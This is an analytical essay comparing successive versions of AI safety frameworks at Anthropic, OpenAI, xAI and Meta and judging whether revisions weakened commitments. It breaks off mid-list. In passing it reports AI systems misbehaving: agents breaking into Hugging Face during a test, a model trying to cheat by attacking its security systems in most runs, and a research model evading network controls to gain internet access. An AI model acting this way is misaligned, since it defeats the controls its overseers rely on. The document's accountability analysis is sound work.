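When Congress raised its deficit limits in 1987, anyone could compare them with two official forecasts. AI safety frameworks rarely allow such a comparison, because the company that makes the promise also tests its models and decides when one has reached a threshold. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first such framework in September 2023 and keeps the earlier versions on its website, so an assessor can compare the texts and then look for evidence of what the company was about to do when it changed them.

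The Responsible Scaling Policy long required stricter protections for more capable models, in tiers that Anthropic calls AI Safety Levels (ASLs). In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), ASL-2 is a baseline that should stop most opportunistic attackers. ASL-3 adds defences against persistent misuse and against theft by groups such as criminal gangs. ASL-4 would have to stop states from stealing a model. Each level has a deployment standard, which covers misuse by users, and a security standard, which covers theft of the model's weights. The weights are the numbers that make a trained model work, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards.

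### Nine versions and the power to change them

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers every version up to July 2026, so later comparisons may need a newer one.

| Version | Effective | Main changes, on Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First version |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Adds a threshold for automated AI research; turns the autonomous replication threshold into a checkpoint that prompts more testing; makes tests and safeguards less prescriptive |
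| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Adds a threshold for helping state weapons programmes; splits the AI research threshold in two; drops the promise to define the next level's tests |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excludes more insiders from the ASL-3 security standard |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Comprehensive rewrite |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold and the company's freedom to pause |
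| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Gives an outside trust powers over external review |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revises the AI research threshold again; narrows staff access to unredacted risk reports |

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes. The board of directors approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that also receives the company's risk assessments. The trust can advise against a change but has no vote, and nobody else outside the company has a formal role.

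Version 2.2 committed Anthropic to publishing a new version of the policy before it took effect. Version 3.4 lets the company publish on the effective date. The changelog entries don't mention this difference, although the entry for 3.0 only calls that version a comprehensive rewrite and links to a separate explanation. Neither version sets a notice period, so Anthropic can publish a weaker policy and rely on it the same day.

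Under version 2.2, Anthropic also interprets its own commitments. If the wording was unintentionally ambiguous, the company would follow the judgement of the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer and aim to clarify the text in the next update.

Anthropic has published a redline, a marked-up comparison with the previous text, for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3. Its web page lists none for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0, which include the two largest rewrites. For those versions, an assessor has to compare the old and new texts directly.

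Some changes followed a breach. On the day version 2.0 took effect, Anthropic disclosed that it had fallen short of the first version in a few ways. It finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the required safety margin. Version 2.0 extended the interval to six months and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, which seems fair for a three-day delay. They still count as breaches of version 1.0 followed by a lawful change, as with the American gambling commitment.

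### Defining the next level in advance

The changelog describes an earlier commitment by Anthropic to "define" the evaluations for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. For example, by the time it had models that needed ASL-3 protections, it would have defined the tests that would warn of a model needing ASL-4 protections. The changelog's wording is Anthropic's later paraphrase, so an assessor should use the 2023 text as the standard.

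The changelog lists the removal under version 2.1, where Anthropic wrote that it had "decided not to maintain" the promise. That wording leaves open whether the promise was still in version 2.0, the 2024 rewrite, whose changelog entry doesn't mention it. Version 2.0 also redefined the levels, so that "ASL" referred to sets of safeguards and no longer to models. An assessor who needs the exact date should search the text of version 2.0.

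Anthropic replaced the promise with a commitment to reconsider all its capability thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It would also describe the safeguards for each threshold "as soon as feasible", and at the latest before training or deploying a model that reached it. Suppose a company's models first need ASL-3 in May and ASL-4 the following March. Under the old promise, the tests for ASL-4 are due in May. Under the new commitments, the company must reconsider its thresholds in May but can wait until March to describe the ASL-4 safeguards.

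Anthropic argued that capability thresholds do not naturally fall into discrete levels, so a fixed sequence added needless complexity. This argument has some merit, since a model might be dangerous in biology long before it can automate research. But the company could have kept the deadline and applied it to each threshold separately. Its web page described version 2.1 as "minor updates". The page mentioned the new commitment to reconsider thresholds but not the commitment it replaced, so only readers who opened the policy itself would have learned about the removal.

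Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections within two months of the change. Whether it would then have breached the old promise depends on what counts as "defining" the evaluations. Version 2.2, then in force, described the next biological threshold, which a model would cross if it could help a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists approximate a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. The policy also required a follow-up assessment to confirm that a model needing ASL-3 did not also need ASL-4. On a lenient reading, that would have kept the promise. If the promise meant publishing specific tests in advance, Anthropic would have broken it, because the policy had stopped using prespecified tests in 2024.

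The protections required at the next level, ASL-4, were less developed than the threshold, and version 2.2 left the details to "a future update". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, note that Anthropic never clearly defined the ASL-4 standards before version 3.0 dropped them. If the company had been required to define them in 2025, it might have had to admit a year earlier that it did not expect to meet them.

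### Which insiders the security standard covers

The ASL-3 security standard requires Anthropic to be "highly protected" against most attempts to steal a model's weights. According to the changelog, before 14 May 2025 the standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 excludes all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones.

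The new wording defines sophistication by access. A "basic" insider has no access to the systems that process model weights, while a "sophisticated" insider has lasting access or can request it for a limited time. The standard therefore doesn't cover employees with no special skill if their jobs let them get this access, although they are the people best placed to steal the weights.

The standard's main text still lists internal employees among the attackers it covers. The exclusion is in a footnote to that list, so an assessor who compares only the main provisions could miss it. Anthropic did announce the change in the changelog and on its web page, where it called the amendment a minor revision.

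Anthropic argued that the dangers behind ASL-3 did not depend much on insiders. Its biological threat model involved large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. The company thought this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets around the safeguards, than from theft. Also, few employees could steal the weights. For automated AI research, Anthropic was more worried about AI systems sabotaging its work from inside.

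The point about sabotage is reasonable, but the biological argument is weaker. Having few insiders makes theft less likely but doesn't limit the harm, since one employee who published the weights could give everyone an unguarded model. If the company already thought insiders were a minor concern, it could have said so in October 2024, when it rewrote the list of attackers the standard covered.

Anthropic narrowed the standard shortly before it was due to apply for the first time. Later the same month, the company released Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3. The previous version had been in force for 44 days.

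The best evidence on whether Anthropic would have breached the old text is a later account by Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting of version 3.0. He recalled that some people thought ASL-3 was meant to stop even sophisticated technical employees with authorised access from stealing the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time the company had. Others had understood that the goal did not cover sophisticated insiders, and he thought Anthropic probably met that lower bar. If the old standard covered skilled employees acting alone, as its narrow exclusion suggests, Anthropic probably did not meet it in May 2025.

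Anthropic might still have avoided a breach without the amendment. The policy allowed the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. The company could also have delayed the release. Since the same two executives decided whether the standard was met, they might have concluded that protection against "most" attackers did not require protection against these ones. By amending the footnote, Anthropic avoided having to defend that conclusion in public.

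### The promise to pause

Version 2.2 opened by describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept risks "below acceptable levels". Under that version, if a model needed ASL-3 protections that Anthropic could not put in place, even through interim measures, the company would withdraw it from use or, if the missing protections were for security, delete its weights. If a model still in training became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, Anthropic would pause training until that security was in place.

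Version 2.2 spelled out these steps only for ASL-3. A pause at the next level would have been based on the general commitment, a requirement for ASL-4 security at the higher AI research threshold, and an expectation that the higher weapons threshold would need ASL-4 too. Since Anthropic hadn't said in detail what ASL-4 required, an outsider would have found it hard to tell whether the company had met it.

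The promise also had an escape clause. According to Williams and Freund, the original version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor recklessly scaling towards imminent global catastrophe. Version 2.0 broadened this to cover any developer that had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, if its actions posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards, but it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The version 2.0 changelog, which lists the changes the company considered most notable, omits this one.

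In February 2026, version 3.0 replaced the general promise with commitments that depend on what competitors do. These survive in version 3.4.

| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards fall short, and less careful rivals are close behind | Pause, or invoke the escape clause | No commitment to delay |
| Safeguards fall short, and Anthropic clearly leads | Pause | Delay until it can make a strong safety argument or loses its lead |
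| Safeguards fall short, and every relevant rival has strong ones | Pause | Delay until it matches the rivals |
| A rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | No specific commitment | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The commitments in the middle two rows apply only to models that cross the threshold for automated AI research. A model that could help a well-funded team design new biological weapons, but could not automate AI research, would not trigger them. Anthropic promises to protect such a model at least as strongly as ASL-3 requires, and across more kinds of use. Under version 2.2, it expected such a model to need ASL-4. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it is in the lead and how good its rivals' safeguards are.

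The research threshold is demanding. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. In Anthropic's example of doubling, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the speed, the gain in one year would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

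Version 3.4 adds that progress must be double both the rate the company would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much. Suppose progress was ninefold a year before AI contributed much, and would since have slowed to threefold without AI tools, but the tools keep it at ninefold. They have produced two years' progress in one, since 3 × 3 = 9, but the threshold isn't met because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend is more likely to continue than to speed up. That is defensible for a threshold meant to detect runaway improvement, and the company announced the revision openly. But AI could be doing much of AI research before the remaining promises to delay apply.

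### Was the pause about to bind?

Anthropic would not have been in breach of the old text on the day it replaced it. Two weeks earlier, on 10 February 2026, it had reported that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the lower of its two AI research thresholds, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. It added that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and relied on more subjective judgement than it would like.

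Crossing that threshold would not necessarily have required a pause. Version 2.2 required ASL-3 security, which Anthropic had already activated, and an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risk from models pursuing goals of their own. Anthropic had already done much of the work for that case in its recent report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. Version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the promise to write an affirmative case, although Anthropic's new risk reports may contain similar analysis. The affirmative case was therefore the most immediate obligation that the rewrite removed.

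The higher thresholds were a bigger problem. Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable probability of reaching them within two years. He did not believe the company could secure its models against states by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting its work so severely that the effect would be similar. He also thought such a pause would do little good if other developers carried on.

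Under the timing test for fiscal rules, this change looks like avoidance, although the forecast gave only a probability of a breach and Anthropic disclosed it when it made the change. Unlike Congress, Anthropic could still have kept its promise by pausing, as Canada could have kept its own by buying credits. The amendment saved Anthropic from having to choose between very expensive compliance and a breach.

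Karnofsky disagreed that this was the main reason. He said the rewrite was mainly meant to correct design flaws, and that the old policy was distorting the company's judgement. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed a high threshold, it might have to stop work, so staff were under enormous pressure to find that models were below it. He didn't think the company had made unreasonable calls as a result. Such pressure is a serious argument against attaching severe consequences to a threshold that the promisor assesses itself. Independent assessment would have addressed the same problem without removing the consequence, though he thought suitable outside reviewers were still hard to find.

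In November 2026, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reported, citing the Financial Times, that Anthropic had activated part of the policy as it prepared to list on the stock market. The article is a short AI-written summary, so it is weak evidence. An assessor would need Anthropic's own notice to establish which threshold was involved, and could then compare it with the thresholds in version 2.2, which may show what the old text would have required.

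### Whether readers should have expected it

Anthropic and its critics disagree more about how people were entitled to understand the policy than about its wording. Karnofsky pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned in the text that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He regarded the original as a first version, and said he would have argued for a much less ambitious one if he had expected people to treat any loosening as dishonourable. He also conceded that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic had made a binding promise to pause unilaterally, and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

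The documents support his claim that Anthropic had the power to revise the policy. Version 2.2 contains the amendment procedure and the escape clause, and it doesn't forbid amendments that weaken the policy. But the escape clause doesn't justify the rewrite by itself. It applied when another developer had passed or was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and it would have required Anthropic to acknowledge the danger. Even in version 3.4, Anthropic says the scenario it fears, in which careful developers pause and careless ones set the pace, "has not yet arisen". Like Congress in 1987, Anthropic seems to have amended its commitment when it could not rely on its escape clause.

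One critic who replied to Karnofsky online recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees had told him that the policy tied the company's hands. He had been complaining that Anthropic had broken a vaguer promise not to push AI capabilities forward, and the employees had answered that the scaling policy was an explicit commitment and that he should hold the company to it. Another critic said people had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but had made career decisions on the understanding that the basic promise to pause would remain.

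Others quoted an earlier article in which Karnofsky had described commitments to delay development if the required safeguards were not ready. He replied that the same article had recommended escape clauses, and that he had always expected such policies to work mainly by leading to regulation. He thought there was probably some truth in the claims about broken promises, but asked for specifics because he had seen few examples of who had promised what to whom.

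An assessor can check the text and the earlier articles, but not private conversations. The recollections are still some evidence, because Karnofsky's concession is consistent with them. Williams and Freund also conclude that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding commitment and did not correct it. They were less concerned about losing the promise than they might have been, partly because they already thought the company was unlikely to pause and partly because the escape clause had always made the commitment conditional.

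One of the critics concluded more broadly that a company has not committed itself to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. An Anthropic employee had defended the policy in an earlier argument by pointing out that it stated clearly when the company would pause. In the new dispute he maintained that this had been true, and that whether Anthropic might later rewrite those conditions was a separate question. Both points are correct, because a promise can be precise about when the company will pause and still be open to change at any time.

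Karnofsky objected to the phrase "at any time". He had begun pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, and it took a year. The delay suggests that internal approval does slow changes somewhat, at least large ones. He was therefore already arguing for a less binding policy when Anthropic adopted versions 2.1 and 2.2, although his account does not link those amendments to that effort.

Williams and Freund changed their minds as they studied the new policy. Their first reaction was rather negative, mainly because dropping the promise to pause made it more likely that Anthropic would deploy models with unacceptable risks. A company that publishes a report admitting high risk and carries on will probably attract less scrutiny from the public, and perhaps from regulators, than one that breaks a promise to pause. They also worried that companies which had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's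 would weaken them too, without adding anything in return.

They nevertheless came to prefer the open rewrite to the alternatives. If Anthropic had kept the promise and paused, it would have fallen behind its competitors and, by its own account, lost its ability to do safety research. If it had kept the promise and later used the escape clause, it would have had a reason to understate how much its own models added to the risk. This reasoning is persuasive if the company was never going to pause. It is less relevant to whether Anthropic should have made the promise, or how long it should have let people rely on it.

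### What Anthropic added

The rewrite left existing protections in place. Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 protections, or "equally or more robust measures", which is in effect a non-backsliding clause for one level of safeguards. Williams and Freund stress that the weakened commitments covered stronger protections that the company had not yet built.

Version 3.0 also introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. They cover all its public models and any internal models it judges to pose significantly greater risks in certain areas. The company must explain why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. If a decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that rivals would create the danger anyway, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. The trust still has no vote on changes to the policy itself.

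The other main addition is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of dated goals. Anthropic calls them ambitious but achievable and says they are not hard commitments. It says it will "strive to avoid" lowering them only because it can't meet them, which is much weaker than a ban. One goal was for Anthropic to find ways around its own safeguards at least as well as the outsiders it pays to do so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, ahead of a January 2027 target. The page keeps the goal's original wording, so readers can compare it with the reported result, but Anthropic itself judged whether the goal was met.

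Karnofsky argued that achievable goals like these change behaviour more than distant ones. His example was the old policy, which had pushed teams across the company to make its models more resistant to jailbreaks than they would otherwise have been. This supports his case, but it also shows that a precise commitment had some effect on the company while it lasted. The teams did this work when the policy still included the threat of a pause.

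Later versions strengthened some commitments and weakened others. Version 3.2 allowed the trust to demand external review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 required Anthropic to disclose every redaction in a public report, but it also reduced the group guaranteed to see the unredacted text from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information. Most staff will still see a minimally redacted version, but fewer of them can tell whether the redactions hide something important. Unless the trust requests an outside review, Anthropic must get one only if a report covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold and the company's executives, board or trust decide that the public version leaves out too much.

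## Comparing versions at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

None of Anthropic's models had triggered its promise to pause when the company replaced it. OpenAI found that a model had reached the company's highest threshold while OpenAI was still planning to rewrite the rules for that threshold. An assessor therefore has to check OpenAI's conduct against the old wording, and then check whether and how the company changes that wording.

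### What OpenAI promised at the Critical level

OpenAI published its first safety framework in December 2023 and replaced it on 15 April 2025 with the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The new version covers three kinds of ability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model at High makes existing ways of causing severe harm significantly more dangerous, while a model at Critical could create an unprecedented one. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

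The 2025 version is narrower than the first in some respects. OpenAI stopped treating persuasion as a tracked risk and left it to its usage policies. It also moved nuclear risks, and a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, into "research categories", which it mainly promises to study. OpenAI listed these changes in a changelog and gave reasons. For example, it said that much of the knowledge needed to build a nuclear weapon is classified. An assessor who compares only the thresholds that remain would miss the ones OpenAI dropped.

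A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI's stated response to such a model is to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". Read literally, this ends the halt once OpenAI has specified the standards, even if it has not yet met them. A separate rule requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development of a model at the Critical level, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

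OpenAI left several of these words undefined. It did not explain whether "further development" covers only the model that crossed the threshold or all its successors too, or whether testing counts. It did not promise to publish the standards. The document's detailed security practices and examples of safeguards apply to the High level. However, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. A forum critique of the 2025 text, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, also observed that the company had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities.

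The people who apply the rule work for the company. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders reviews the test results and makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can act without the group. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. Changes to the framework go through the same process.

### Astra reaches the threshold

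In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Astra, a model OpenAI was preparing for release, was not involved. But OpenAI's tests of Astra in early August showed a large advance in its hacking ability, and the company made several announcements over the next four weeks.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI concluded about Astra | What it did about development |
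|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It "cannot rule out" the Critical level | Paused Astra activities that did not meet new security controls |
| 18 August | Astra may be Critical | Reported a two-week pause in some training; kept its largest planned run on hold; continued some Astra work |
| 28 August | No new finding | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Astra is Critical, and its safeguards are sufficient for release | Still held back some smaller experimental runs |

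OpenAI published the first announcement, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the day after it reached its conclusion. The company said it was introducing controls including isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the model's weights. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing work on its own model because of cyber concerns. Axios contrasted it with Anthropic's retreat in February from its promise to pause.

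Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown in more detail. The company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Some Astra training and testing already met the new security requirements and went ahead, but a significant number of Astra workloads remained paused. OpenAI also announced that it would "evolve" its framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that a rewrite was already in progress and noted that most of the framework dated back to 2023.

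OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) settled the question of Astra's level. In expert-led tests, the model found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and built an attack from them that ran commands on the user's computer when the browser opened a file. It also combined several operating system flaws to move from an ordinary account to full control. When tested on 20 recently disclosed flaws in a browser component, it found and used two others that nobody had reported. The threshold had been theoretical until then, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*.

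OpenAI decided in the same announcement that Astra's safeguards were good enough for release. When OpenAI tried to trick the models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. OpenAI also uses separate filters and monitoring, and it initially limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. These are substantial improvements, but OpenAI designed and ran the tests, decided what result was enough, and did not publish a pass mark.

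### Did OpenAI keep to the old wording?

The answer depends first on when Astra reached the Critical level. If that was on 1 September, OpenAI has a good case, because by then it had described the protections a Critical model needed and judged that Astra had them. The halt would therefore have ended immediately.

However, Astra had its abilities before OpenAI announced them, and an earlier date is also consistent with OpenAI's own practice. In its separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, OpenAI explained that, out of caution, it had treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. By that standard, Astra became Critical in early August. The *Preparedness Framework* does not require this practice and leaves the decision to judgement based on all the evidence, but OpenAI would have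 to explain why it was less cautious about the higher threshold.

If the rule applied from 7 August, it matters whether OpenAI had specified the standards by then. It had certainly specified something, because it was pausing activities that did not meet its new controls. By 18 August the requirements were fairly concrete. For example, staff were expected to stop an activity if monitoring raised a top-priority alert and they could not show within 30 minutes that it was false. OpenAI estimated that such monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it covered. But OpenAI also said it had defined these security requirements over several weeks, and it did not set out what Critical models needed against misuse until 1 September.

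The strongest case for a breach therefore concerns the first part of August, when OpenAI continued some Astra work and may not have finished writing the standards. OpenAI's strongest defence is that this work already met the new controls. Its handling of the large training run fits the old rule better. It held the run back, put new safety and security requirements in place, and restarted it on 28 August. The run was for future versions of Astra, so OpenAI may have been stricter about the next model than about the one that raised the concern.

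An outsider can't tell whether OpenAI complied with the halt rule, because the company has not published a document called a Critical standard or given the date when it finished one. The rule turned out to be less precise than it looked. This evidence doesn't justify recording either a breach or a kept promise, so the fairest entry is that OpenAI has not shown that it complied. Only the company's own assessment supports the claim that it met its separate duty to have adequate safeguards during development.

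OpenAI had expected to update the framework before a model became Critical, but it did not. An expectation is weaker than a promise, so this is not a breach. It still matters for the other entries, because an update would have given outsiders a text to compare with the company's conduct in August.

The two-week pause is poor evidence that the halt rule worked. OpenAI attributed it to the Hugging Face incident and used the time to secure its training systems. A later pause came closer to the ordinary meaning of "halt". On 20 September a research model in training got around the network controls and gained limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's later account. OpenAI was evidently able to stop this work, but in August it had chosen a narrower response,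 which may or may not have satisfied the halt rule.

### A rewrite that had not yet appeared

OpenAI announced the rewrite 11 days after it first suspected that Astra was Critical, and two weeks before it confirmed this. If OpenAI had removed the halt rule between the suspicion and the confirmation, the amendment would have looked like avoidance under the timing test used for fiscal rules. But OpenAI amended nothing in August, and it does not appear to have published a new *Preparedness Framework* by the end of November 2026.

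OpenAI changed its practices instead and described them in blog posts. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI wrote that it was working on "a framework to codify these practices". By 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI required a safety review before a model moved from research to use by employees, and another before release. It also trained its most advanced models without live internet access and was holding back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

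Several of these practices go further than the 2025 text. For example, in cybersecurity that text required safeguards against a misbehaving High-level model only for large-scale internal use, while OpenAI now monitors all internal deployments that use tools. But a post describing what a company does is easier to abandon than a framework with thresholds and a changelog. The wording can also be looser. In the November post, OpenAI wrote that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas the 2025 framework makes the group responsible for reviewing every covered deployment. The framework still governs, so the post does not weaken that duty, but a new version of the framework might adopt the softer phrase.

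OpenAI's second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, could also mislead an assessor. Its highest cyber tier repeats the definition of the Critical level almost word for word but does not require OpenAI to halt development. OpenAI may approve a model for continued development if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. An assessor who checked only this document would find no requirement to stop work on Astra. But when OpenAI (2026) published it, the company called the *Preparedness Framework* "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, so the halt rule remained in force.

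The procedures for changing the two documents differ as well. OpenAI promises to publish material changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, with reasons, within 30 days of making them, so a weaker rule could apply for up to a month before the public saw it. OpenAI set no publication deadline for changes to the *Preparedness Framework*. It promised to review that document at least once a year and "potentially update" it, so it could complete a review without changing the document or publishing anything.

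When a new version appears, the April 2025 text is the one to compare it with, because it was in force when Astra crossed the threshold. The new version will probably be longer and contain more safeguards, which could make it look stronger overall. But if it would clearly have allowed all the Astra work that OpenAI continued in August 2026, while the old text may have required a halt, OpenAI has weakened that obligation. It might still have good reasons, since monitored training could be safer than the unmonitored training that the old rule allowed below the threshold.

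### Permission to follow a rival

The 2025 framework also allows OpenAI to lower safeguards without changing the text. OpenAI wrote in its announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that the line had drawn criticism.

The full clause is more restrictive than that sentence alone. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that the other developer has released or developed such a system. It can then lower the safeguards it requires, but only for the kind of ability concerned, such as cyberattacks. It must judge that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and must publicly acknowledge the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that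 claim.

The clause is based on the idea that one company's caution achieves less when attackers can use another company's model. Suppose a rival's unprotected model creates a 5% yearly chance of a severe cyberattack, and OpenAI's model would add 0.1 percentage points with full safeguards or 0.5 points with lighter ones. Switching to lighter safeguards would raise the total from 5.1% to 5.5%. OpenAI might not consider that a meaningful increase, though the risk from its own model would be five times as high. If five developers each made the same choice, the total would rise from 5.5% to 7.5%. OpenAI did not define "meaningfully" or say whether it would consider similar decisions by other companies.

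If OpenAI used this permission properly, it would comply with the wording in force, just as a government complies when it uses a valid escape clause. Comparing versions of the document reveals amendments but not uses of the permission, which leave the text unchanged. To find those, an assessor has to look for the public acknowledgement or for evidence that the safeguards have changed. If OpenAI lowered its safeguards because of a rival and did not acknowledge it, that would be a breach, even though the text had allowed the lower level.

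OpenAI did not promise to restore its safeguards if the rival later improved, so the clause is not quite an escape clause in the sense used for treaties. The reduction could last indefinitely, as an amendment does. But unlike an amendment, the clause gives some advance warning, since anyone who read the framework in April 2025 could see that its safeguards partly depended on competitors.

Amending the framework is also easier for OpenAI than using the clause. An amendment needs a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group and a decision by OpenAI's leadership. It does not require a dangerous release by a rival, a finding about overall risk, a public acknowledgement or a minimum level of protection. OpenAI could amend the framework to relax the clause's conditions or to lower the safeguards directly, so the conditions restrain the company only as long as it chooses to keep them.

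OpenAI may also struggle to meet the first condition. In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), OpenAI complained that it was increasingly making important safety decisions without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards. Its researchers can test how easily a rival's public model helps with an attack, but they can't see how well the rival protects its weights or monitors its staff. OpenAI would therefore find it hard to confirm that a rival lacks comparable safeguards, or to prove that its own remain better.

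OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its three announcements about Astra in August and September. It presented its measures as a response to its own model and the Hugging Face incident, and it added safeguards.

Google DeepMind's framework also contains a provision on risk relative to competitors. As with OpenAI's clause, how much it permits depends especially on who must confirm what the competitor has done, whether the company must announce that it is relying on the provision, and whether its safeguards have a minimum level. Without a duty to announce, outsiders may never learn that the company has used the provision. If the company judges risk relative to competitors as part of its ordinary assessment, there may not even be a distinct decision to announce.

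### Revisions at xAI and Meta

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, published a draft framework in February 2025 and a revised one in August. The revision changed what the company had written about external testing and made some of the wording more discretionary. A company that once wrote that it "will" give outside testers access before each release, and now writes that it "may", can release every model without outside tests and never break the commitment. A comparison of the two texts has to look at the verbs as well as the subjects they cover, because both versions could have a section on external testing.

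An assessor can use xAI's February draft as the baseline, because it was public for six months and was the best evidence during that time of what xAI intended to do. But a company that labels a document a draft is warning readers that the terms may change, so it would be harsh to treat every difference as a broken expectation. Recording that the baseline was a draft lets readers decide how much weight to give the changes.

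Meta's 2026 revision mostly added commitments to its earlier framework, which OpenAI had drawn on in 2025 when choosing which abilities to track. The revision may still have weakened or removed some commitments, and a new promise in one area does not make up for a weaker one in another. A company that adds five reporting duties and removes one condition on release has more commitments than before, but it may have dropped the one people relied on. The additions also give Meta more promises to break, and an assessor shouldn't treat a breach of a new promise as evidence that Meta has become less reliable than a company that promised nothing.

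## Coding each change as weaker, stronger or unannounced

Comparisons of safety frameworks tend to start from the changes critics have noticed. Critics mostly write about weakenings, so an assessor who relies on them will find plenty of weakenings and miss the changes nobody discussed. A safer method is to list every commitment in the old version, find out what happened to each one, and check whether the company disclosed any change.

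*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) did this for the twelve developers that published frameworks after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The study collected every public version, along with each company's own account of what it had changed. Seven developers had published at least two versions, giving 19 pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu traced 710 commitments across 12 of those pairs.

### Listing the commitments

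An assessor first needs the right texts, and a version number may not be enough to identify them. Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced without changing the version number. Most of the replacements fixed typing errors or links, but Meta's replacement for version 1.1 narrowed the whole framework from models that match or exceed the frontier to only those that exceed it. It's worth saving a dated copy of each file.

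Zhu counts a sentence as a commitment if its subject is the company or a named role inside it, and it states a promise, an intention or a permission to act. Descriptions of current practice ("we test every model") count too, because readers of a policy take them as standing promises. Conditional promises also count. Definitions, descriptions of risk, statements of other people's duties and reports of past tests do not.

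Each commitment has one of four strengths:

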